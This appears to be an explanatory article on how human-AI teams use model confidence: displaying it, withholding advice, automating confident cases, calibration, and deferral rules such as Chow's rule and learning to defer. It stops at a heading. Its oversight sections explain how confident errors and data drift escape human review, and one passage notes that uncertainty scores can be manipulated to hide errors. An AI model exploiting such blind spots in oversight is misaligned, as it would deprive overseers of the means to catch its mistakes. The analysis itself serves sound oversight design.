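# Showing a model's uncertainty or acting on it in human-AI teams

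## Two ways to use a model's uncertainty

A machine-learning model that reads X-rays, sorts loan applications or screens online posts can give each answer with a confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. Many models already compute this number when choosing the answer. An organisation that pairs such a model with human staff can use the number in two ways. It can show the number to the person who decides, or it can build the number into the workflow. In the second case, the model can give no answer when it is uncertain, or uncertain cases can go to a person while confident answers take effect without human review.

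Acting on a model's uncertainty is an old idea. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces it to work from 1970 and says one attraction is that people have to decide only a small number of cases. Assistance, in which a person decides with the model's output in view, is by far the most popular way to build a human-AI team, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Both approaches are meant to keep people in control where errors are costly, but they give people different work and different chances to stop a mistake.

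### Three designs

A confidence display shows a person the model's answer and its confidence in that answer, and the person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might read a head scan beside the output "bleeding, 92%" and then accept or reject that answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) explains that the person needs a signal that changes from case to case, because a model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

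When advice is withheld, the model gives no answer on uncertain cases, and a person still decides every case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI tool estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers replaced the estimates they had marked as potentially harmful with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested a similar approach with personal finance decisions. On some decisions, their AI adviser displayed only "No advice available," and the participant chose unaided.

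Under selective automation, the system decides the cases where the model is confident and sends the rest to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, designed such a system for motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where roughly seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model scores each picture, and a person labels only those whose score falls in an uncertain band. At the setting the researchers chose, a person would label about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month, which would take at most three hours instead of the 302 needed to check them all. The pictures sent to a person were harder for the model, which was right on 57.7% of them in test data, compared with 97.8% of the pictures it kept.

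These last two designs are described in the same terms, but they differ in who decides the cases on which the model does *not* abstain. The word "abstention" is used for both, and Jabbour and colleagues and Bondi and colleagues both call their design "selective prediction". Yet the clinicians decided every case, while the people who label the Serengeti pictures would never see about 99% of them. Deferral, in the strict sense, means that the model hands a case and the decision on it to a person. Withholding advice is not deferral in that sense, because the person had the decision all along.

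Nalisnick and colleagues make the same distinction. They classify confidence display and withheld advice as assistance, and selective automation as delegation. Online platforms commonly use delegation to moderate content. A model detects posts that plainly break the rules, and people judge the ambiguous ones. The taxonomy also includes combination, in which a formula merges the person's and the model's predictions. For instance, one astronomy project identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network.

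An organisation can also combine the two designs. In the clinicians' study, the screen for one patient could show a score for pneumonia and withhold the score for heart failure. An organisation that automates the model's confident cases must still decide what people see on the others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in their setting automated the confident cases and showed people the model's prediction on the uncertain ones.

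### Measuring the estimate and the team

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a confidence estimate that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

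A model can have one property without the other. A model that is right on 88% of cases and reports 88% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. *System Switch* (2026) measured both properties in a group of models that chose commands in games, and the best-calibrated ones ranked only in the middle on discrimination. Li and Steyvers add that developers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers, while better discrimination usually takes a change to the model or its training. This matters most for designs that act on the confidence number, because a threshold sorts cases by rank, and rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order cannot improve the sorting.

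Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers rather than abstains. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) pairs it with selective risk, the average loss on the answered cases. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones well.

People over-rely on a model when they follow it and it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it and it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. A person who just follows the model more often will over-rely more and under-rely less, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

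A team achieves complementarity when it performs better than the better of its two members alone, a demanding standard that teams usually miss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The teams outperformed humans alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they performed worse than the better member by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The synthesis excluded simple predictive classifiers, but the same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly non-generative systems, also found a shortfall (g = −0.23). Teams that divided the labour did somewhat better, which is mildly encouraging for selective automation, although that analysis was exploratory and cannot establish cause.

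### A worked example

In an invented workload of 1,000 cases, a model is confident on 800 and gets 95% of them right. It is uncertain on the other 200 and gets 60% right. A human working alone gets 85% of the first group right and 75% of the second. If the model reports 95% confidence on the first group and 60% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC (with ties counting as half) is about 0.77.

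The model alone gets 880 right and the human alone 830. Selective automation assigns each group of cases to whichever member is better at it, so the team gets 760 + 150 = 910 right, with a coverage of 80%. The team's advantage over either member alone is called complementarity. Of the 90 remaining errors, 50 are the human's. The other 40 are confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model assigns high confidence, and no person sees them.

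When a team uses a confidence display, the result depends on the reviewer. Suppose a careful reviewer decides the 200 uncertain cases alone, corrects 20 of the model's 40 confident errors and changes none of its correct confident answers. The team then gets 930 cases right. Another reviewer might follow the model on 700 of the 800 confident cases and 100 of the 200 uncertain ones, choosing them without regard to whether the model is right, and decide the rest with the usual human accuracy. That team gets 665 + 85 + 60 + 75 = 885 cases right, only five more than the model alone, even though the reviewer looked at all 1,000 cases.

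| Arrangement | Right, of 800 confident | Right, of 200 uncertain | Total right | Errors no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 760 | 120 | 880 | 120 |
| Human alone | 680 | 150 | 830 | 0 |
| Selective automation | 760 | 150 | 910 | 40 |
| Display, careful reviewer | 780 | 150 | 930 | 0 |
| Display, indiscriminate reviewer | 750 | 135 | 885 | 0 |

If the reviewer handles the uncertain cases equally well under both designs, display beats automation only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce among the confident cases. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in those cases, so the reviewer has to overturn wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which they overturn right ones. Correcting 20 of the 40 errors brings no gain if the reviewer also changes 20 of the 760 right answers, under 3%, to wrong ones.

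That makes the careful reviewer an optimistic assumption. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI adviser that was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, while the example requires 19 times. People would presumably override a more accurate and visibly confident model less often, so the figures do not carry over directly, but the gap is large.

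The table has no separate row for withheld advice because the calculation is the same as for display. The person sees the model's answer on the 800 confident cases and decides the other 200 without it. The calculation is the same only if people who know the model has abstained decide as they would have alone, and Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did not quite do so.

### Team accuracy and oversight

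The totals in the table measure team accuracy and count every error alike. They don't measure oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed to the extent that harms become rarer and less severe. The paper distinguishes three levels of ambition. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough to reach complementarity. Selective automation relies on handover, while a confidence display requires people to detect errors, which is harder.

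A team can be highly accurate with weak oversight, as in the case with 910 right answers and 40 errors that no one could catch. Lower accuracy with apparently stronger oversight is no safer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a human reviewer appears to be in control but lacks something control requires, such as time, expertise, evidence or authority. The case in which the reviewer reached 885 right answers may be an example.

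Four questions help distinguish real oversight from fictional oversight: who has authority, which errors a person can catch, whether that person has the time and skill to catch them, and whether the system's failures become visible. These overlap with the conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which holds that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

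A person's authority depends on what happens if they do nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human "gate" from a human "switch". A gate must act before any decision is made, as when a system waits for approval. A switch can stop or change a decision that otherwise goes ahead, as when a system allows a short time for a veto. Displaying uncertainty or withholding advice makes the person a gate on every case, while selective automation does so only on the cases it defers. But a gate who approves every case by routine does not oversee anything, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared switch may protect people better. This affects how to read laws that require human involvement.

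Which errors a person can catch depends on which cases they see and what they know. The reviewer never sees the 40 confident errors under selective automation, and sees them under display but will recognise them only with a reason for doubt that the model lacked. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has treated a patient for years and knows things about that patient that no database holds. A reviewer who has only the model's inputs may well get the same cases wrong.

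Time and skill depend partly on workload. In the example, display requires 1,000 reviews and automation requires 200, so with automation the same staff can spend five times as long on each deferred case. Motivation and alertness also matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as being in charge of one's own actions, and so not tired or drunk, and stresses that overseers must stay willing to do the job attentively. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting the model's outputs quickly.

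The last test concerns the whole system rather than a single case. Suppose the model's accuracy on confident cases slips from 95% to 90% while its stated confidence stays the same. Under selective automation, the unseen errors double from 40 to 80, and the people who handle the deferred cases notice nothing because those cases look the same as before. Someone has to check for such a change, for example by reviewing a random sample of 100 automated cases. The sample would contain about five errors before the change and ten after it, a difference that a single check could easily miss. Baum and Laux treat this kind of later review as a separate mode of control because it can correct the system's future behaviour but comes too late for decisions already made.

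## Where the confidence estimate comes from and what it can detect

A confidence estimate is made before anyone knows whether the model's answer is right, so it has to rely on something that tends to accompany right answers, such as the model assigning the answer a high probability or giving the same answer when asked again. Common methods differ in how much computation they need, what access to the model they require, and which mistakes they can detect.

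### How a system obtains the number

A classifier, such as one that sorts head scans into "bleeding" and "no bleeding", computes a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "bleeding" scores 3 and "no bleeding" scores 0, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%, and the larger one is the confidence estimate.

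A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested confidence methods on numerical questions about company filings. One method averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities over the answer. The model already computes these probabilities, but they depend on wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question asking which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The correct answers "concave" and "concave lens" scored 0.82 and 0.59, and the wrong answer "convex" also scored 0.59. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer in a new prompt, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence estimate.

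Agreement among repeated samples gives a confidence estimate without access to the model's probabilities. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and counts how often it gets the same answer. Wang drew eight extra samples per question, so if six matched the original answer, its confidence was 75%. For free text, a variant called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups.

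The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 100. This works through any interface, which helps because commercial providers often withhold token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *ConfidenceBench*, adds that the number may partly reflect how the request is worded.

A probe is a small separate classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. To build one, Wang ran each model on thousands of questions with known answers and marked every response right or wrong. The probe took the activations two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over the tokens of the response, and learned a weighted sum that predicts whether the response is right.

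| Method | Access needed | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | Output probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | One more pass through the model |
| Agreement among samples | Ability to ask repeatedly | One full answer per sample |
| Stated confidence | Ability to ask | A few tokens |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled examples for training | One weighted sum |

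### Calibration error and AUROC by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages those gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives 95% confidence on ten and gets nine right, and it gives 85% on the other ten and gets seven right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the first ten and 0.15 for the second. Each group has half the questions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

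AUROC compares each of the 16 right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 64 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 27 pairs (nine right answers at 95% against three wrong ones at 85%). The two tie in 30 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining seven. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (27 + 15) / 64, or about 0.66.

If the developer corrects the two numbers to 90% and 70%, or replaces both with the model's overall accuracy of 80%, the ECE falls to zero.

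| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 10 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 3 of 4 |
| 90% and 70% | 0 | 0.66 | 3 of 4 |
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 2 of 4, on average |

If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer, its scores can't help a reviewer who has time to check only ten decide which ones to check. Something close to this happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared methods on the same 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. After rescaling, stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.03 against 0.07), but mostly because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy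 differs between confidence bands, so it was the better guide to which answers to check.

### Why recalibration may not help routing

Recalibration adjusts confidence after training, using examples with known answers. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same constant before the softmax step. A constant of 2 turns the head-scan scores of 3 and 0 into 1.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a staircase-shaped curve that never falls.

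Neither curve reverses the order of any two cases, so staff who receive the least confident fifth of cases get essentially the same ones before and after recalibration. In the lens example, Platt scaling changed the three scores from 0.59, 0.59 and 0.82 to 0.67, 0.67 and 0.73, so the wrong answer "convex" still tied with "concave lens".

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this argument formally and identify a small exception. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, because the same constant affects a case with one strong rival class differently from a case with many weak rivals. In their tests on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three networks but barely changed their accuracy at a given coverage. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks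 helped most, because it changed the order of the cases.

Recalibration does help an organisation that sets its threshold as a probability. In the 20-question example, a rule that automates every answer above 80% would automate all 20 before recalibration, with four errors. After the scores are corrected to 90% and 70%, the same rule automates only the first ten, with one error. The organisation could have achieved the same result by raising the threshold to 90% on the original scores, provided it had measured accuracy in each band. A person who reads a displayed score cannot make that adjustment, and may take 95% at face value.

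Confidence can also be badly calibrated and still useful for sorting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) describe an August 2026 test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved nine (10%), for an ECE of 0.51. Yet the AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 problems rated 75% or higher included four of the nine successes. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but a mathematician would have done better to use the ratings to choose where to start than to treat them as literal chances of success.

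### How well current language models judge their own answers

The best models state their confidence about as well as a person does, and others do much worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a single human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newer models.

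A confidence threshold can catch most of one model's errors and none of another's. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models financial questions to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers and got 83% right. A rule that sent answers below 90 to a person would have caught none of its 21 errors. The same rule would have sent 26 of the answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, including eight of its 13 errors. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the exact counts are uncertain.

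Models also state only a few distinct confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can move many cases across it at once. To address this, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities the model assigned to the digits of its stated number, not just the number. In one comparison, this reduced the share of cases the system had to reject to reach 98% accuracy on the rest from 40% to 28%.

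A model's stated confidence may not match its decisions about whether to answer. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated with one another. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which their stated confidence was 90 or more. These were small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

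Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with applying a threshold to the answers of models without this training, at equal coverage. Of the questions that the trained models declined, the original models would have got 84% wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy did equally well, while the figure for one on token probabilities was only 59%. The choice of estimator therefore mattered more than whether the model itself decided to abstain. In the same study, training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals.

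### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar data

A confidence of 60% can reflect an ambiguous case or an unfamiliar one. An ambiguous case might be a scan so blurred that experts disagree about it, which more training data would not settle. An unfamiliar case might be a scan from a type of machine that was rare in the training data, and more examples would help. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

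The distinction matters for deferral because a person can help only by adding something the model lacks. A radiologist who has used the new machine for years may read its scans easily, but a colleague who is sent a blurred scan can add little unless they can order another one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models sensibly stated about 25% confidence on these, though a local resident might know the answer. It isn't possible to tell from the confidence number alone which kind of help a case needs.

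Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, draws a related distinction between missing data and missing context. A film recommender lacks data about a new user, but has plenty of outdated data about a long-standing user whose tastes have changed. Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence signal. When data were missing, a stricter threshold almost always improved accuracy on the accepted cases. When the model was trained on older ratings and tested on later ones, abstaining based on this count did no better than abstaining at random. Disagreement among several models was a better signal of change but did not fully solve the problem.

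Under Doku's theorem, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy as long as average accuracy on the newly excluded cases is no higher than on those that remain. An organisation can test this condition on past cases before deployment, but the result may not hold for new ones.

### When the data change

Every confidence method relies on some signal that has tracked correctness in the past. Distribution shift, a difference between new cases and the data used to build the system, can break that relationship. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, abstaining no longer left the classifiers with the easy cases, and their accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering of the cases would have allowed.

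Probes are especially sensitive to changes in the data because they learn from labelled examples of a particular task. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of them in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Their score is 1 if a method rejects unreliable answers in the ideal order and 0 if it does no better than chance. On short answers from the model Llama-3.1-8B, one simple probe scored 0.63 on the kind of data it was trained on, 0.46 after a mild shift and between 0.26 and 0.35 after larger ones. The probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, and token probability was useless even before the data shifted. The activations still contained information about correctness, since a probe trained on the new data could detect it, but the old probe had learned a pattern that didn't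 fit that data.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes on raw activations were hard to beat on familiar data, but probes on compressed features held up better under distribution shift. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that some probes do transfer. It studied a model that predicts news events and found that, on questions from an unfamiliar sports source, a probe had an expected calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the model's stated confidence.

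Training a model to be better calibrated helps but does not remove the problem. The training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar data, with confidence averaged over repeated samples. The trained model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar data as it had been on familiar data before training.

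Shift affects the designs differently because people may know about a change that the model cannot detect. A radiologist who knows that the hospital replaced its scanner last week can discount the displayed confidence estimates until someone has checked them. If the system instead withholds advice when confidence is low, the threshold may be wrong and the radiologist may see bad advice that should have been withheld, but the radiologist still decides. Under selective automation, the model keeps deciding the cases that pass the old threshold, and the radiologist's knowledge cannot affect scans the radiologist never sees unless someone changes the threshold or switches the automation off.

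The owner of a confidence score used to route cases can also abuse it. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could make its model artificially uncertain about applicants it did not want to serve.

### Why confident errors escape

A confidence estimate can miss errors even when the data have not changed. Agreement between repeated samples measures how repeatable an answer is, so it cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and smaller related models answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. gpt-4.1 was more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini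 but no more accurate. It is now an old model, but an exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found the same pattern.

Asking a second company's model to confirm the answer may not help much. Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Sánchez also found that the six models in the financial test tended to fail on the same questions, although how much their failures overlapped depended on the grading.

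In Wang's results, the model Qwen3-8B answered 70% of the questions about company filings correctly. On about 82% of all questions, its eight extra samples all matched the original answer, but 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If a firm acted automatically on the unanimous answers to 1,000 such questions and sent the rest to analysts, about 190 of the model's 300 errors would take effect without review.

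Within the unanimous group, the low-compute signals were only weakly informative. Across three models of similar size, the best of them, token probabilities or P(True), had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63, while probes reached 0.68 to 0.77. The probes' scores are less impressive given that a probe on a randomly initialised network reached 0.63 using only surface features of the text. Still, the probes' advantage appeared in all three models. It largely disappeared when Wang applied a probe to a second set of financial questions, so a firm would need to train a new probe for each task.

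With a better signal, analysts miss fewer confident errors, but they still miss many. If they could review 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would catch 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident ones by choosing answers by probe score, compared with 37% and 23% by choosing by P(True).

If the firm displays the confidence instead, all of these errors reach an analyst, each with a high confidence score. If it only withholds uncertain answers, the errors look like ordinary advice. The analyst can overrule them in both cases, sometimes without special knowledge. The most common confident error in Wang's study was a miscalculation. The model took the right figures from the filing but used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. An analyst with the same filing could catch this by redoing the calculation, but has little reason to when all eight of the model's answers match.

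## How a system decides to abstain or defer

A system that abstains or defers needs a rule for turning a confidence estimate into an action. The oldest rule compares the expected loss from using the model's answer with the expected loss from asking a person. Later methods make the same comparison but estimate the loss from asking a person separately for each case, which requires data about people that an organisation may not have.

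### Chow's rule

The rule for when to abstain or defer comes from Chow's 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Each rejected case carries a fixed penalty, and the system rejects a case when the expected penalty for the model's answer is higher.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, whether the model or a person makes it. If the model is calibrated and its confidence is p, its answer has an expected loss of 1 − p. If the person gets a share e of cases wrong and their time counts as a loss of c per case, deferring to them has an expected loss of e + c. The system should therefore defer when 1 − p is greater than e + c. With e = 0.10 and c = 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system defers when confidence is below 85%. If the person's time didn't count as a loss, the threshold would rise to 90%. With only two possible answers,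 confidence in the likelier one is at least 50%, so the system should never defer once e + c reaches 0.5.

The rule for rejecting a case doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 80%, answers "negative" if it is below 20%, and rejects the case if the probability is in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer, so an estimate can be badly calibrated far from the threshold without changing any decisions.

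An error in a probability estimate changes the decision when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a model that is overconfident about one class could have a stricter threshold for that class.

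Unequal error costs also break the single threshold. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, set the cost of deferral at the review fee plus the human error rate times the cost of the error in question. Suppose that missing a bleed costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, a review costs 0.1, and the radiologist gets 10% of scans wrong. If a scan has probability p of showing a bleed, the expected costs are:

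- 20p for reporting "no bleeding"
- 1 − p for reporting "bleeding"
- 0.1 + 0.1 × (20p + 1 − p) for deferring

Deferral has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of bleeding, is between about 1% and 28%. The system therefore sends a scan with a 2% chance of bleeding to the radiologist, even though the model gives it a 98% chance of being clear. It reports a scan with a 30% chance as bleeding without deferring.

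### Risk and coverage

To use Chow's rule, a hospital has to measure the harm of a wrong diagnosis and ten minutes of a radiologist's time in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this is difficult in some applications. Selective classification replaces this comparison with a target. The hospital can limit selective risk (the average loss on answered cases) and ask for the highest coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest selective risk.

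Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. The system answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, it answers a random share of them.

In the invented workload of 1,000 cases, the model is right on 95% of 800 confident cases and 60% of 200 uncertain ones. With a 5% limit on selective risk, it can answer only the 800 confident cases. With an 8% limit, it can also answer 75 of the uncertain cases, picked at random, which gives 40 + 30 = 70 errors in 875 answers, or 8%. If the organisation asks for 90% coverage, the model answers 100 of the uncertain cases and its selective risk is 80 / 900, or 8.9%.

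If scans become harder and the model's confidence falls, a fixed confidence threshold sends more of them to radiologists, and the queue grows. If the hospital instead lowers the threshold so that the model keeps answering the same share of scans (its coverage), the radiologists' workload stays the same, but the model answers scans it would previously have sent to them.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses Chow's equations to explain why deferring more cases brings diminishing returns. The system defers the least confident cases first, and the model is most often wrong on those. In the example, deferring the 200 uncertain cases avoids 80 model errors, or 0.4 per case. Deferring 200 of the confident cases as well avoids only 10 more, or 0.05 per case, and the person will make some errors on those cases too.

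A threshold also cannot make up for a poor ordering of cases. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a model falls short of a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The model in the example gets 880 cases right, so with a perfect ordering it could answer 800 without a mistake. It makes 40 errors on the 800 it answers, so its accuracy is five percentage points below the ideal at that coverage.

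### When human accuracy varies

Chow's rule uses one human error rate for all cases. Suppose a radiologist errs on 2% of scans from a familiar machine and 18% of scans from a new one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average error rate is 10%, so the rule gives the same 85% threshold as before if the review cost is 0.05. But the right threshold is 93% for the familiar machine and 77% for the new one. At 85%, the system keeps a familiar scan on which the model is 90% confident, although the radiologist would do better. It also defers a new scan on which the model is 80% confident, although the radiologist gets only 82% of such scans right and the improvement is smaller than the review cost.

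Learning to defer addresses this by estimating, for each case, how likely the expert is to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if only errors count, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. If the expert's time has a cost, the organisation adds it to the expert's error probability. If the total cost of deferring is the same for every case, the rule becomes Chow's.

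The obvious way to apply the rule is to train two models separately, one to predict the label and the other to predict whether the expert will be right. The system then uses the classifier's label or defers to the expert, whichever has the higher predicted probability of being right. This works with enough data and flexible enough models, but it wastes some of the classifier's training on cases the expert will decide.

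Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, where no straight line separates the classes well. In the smaller group, a straight line is the best possible boundary. A classifier trained on all the cases is likely to fit neither group well. If training takes the expert into account, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

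### A loss for training both parts together

Joint training is meant to reduce the number of errors the team makes, but this number is hard to minimise directly because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that training can reduce in small steps.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. A model for K labels produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax formula turns them into shares that add up to 1. The system chooses the label with the largest share, or defers if deferral has the largest share.

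To derive the loss, they give each action a cost on each training example. The correct label costs 0 and every other label costs 1. Deferral costs 0 if the expert was right on that example and 1 if the expert was wrong. Each action then gets a weight equal to the highest cost minus its own cost, and the loss adds up the weights multiplied by −log of the shares. Wrong labels have a weight of 0, so they drop out. The correct label always has a weight of 1, and deferral has a weight of 1 only if the expert was right. Writing q(y) for the share of the correct label, q(defer) for the share of deferral, and r for 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is:

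−log q(y) − r × log q(defer)

An example shows why minimising this loss gives the right decision. Suppose that, among scans that look identical to the model, 70% show a bleed and 30% do not, and the expert reads 80% of them correctly. The average loss is −0.7 log q(bleed) − 0.3 log q(no bleed) − 0.8 log q(defer). This sum is smallest when the shares q are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so the best shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Deferral correctly gets the largest share, because the expert is right 80% of the time and the best label 70%. Each share is the action's probability of being right divided by the same total, so the action most likely to be right always has the largest share.

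A loss is Bayes-consistent if minimising it would also minimise the team's errors, given unlimited data and a model that could represent any function.

### What later losses repaired

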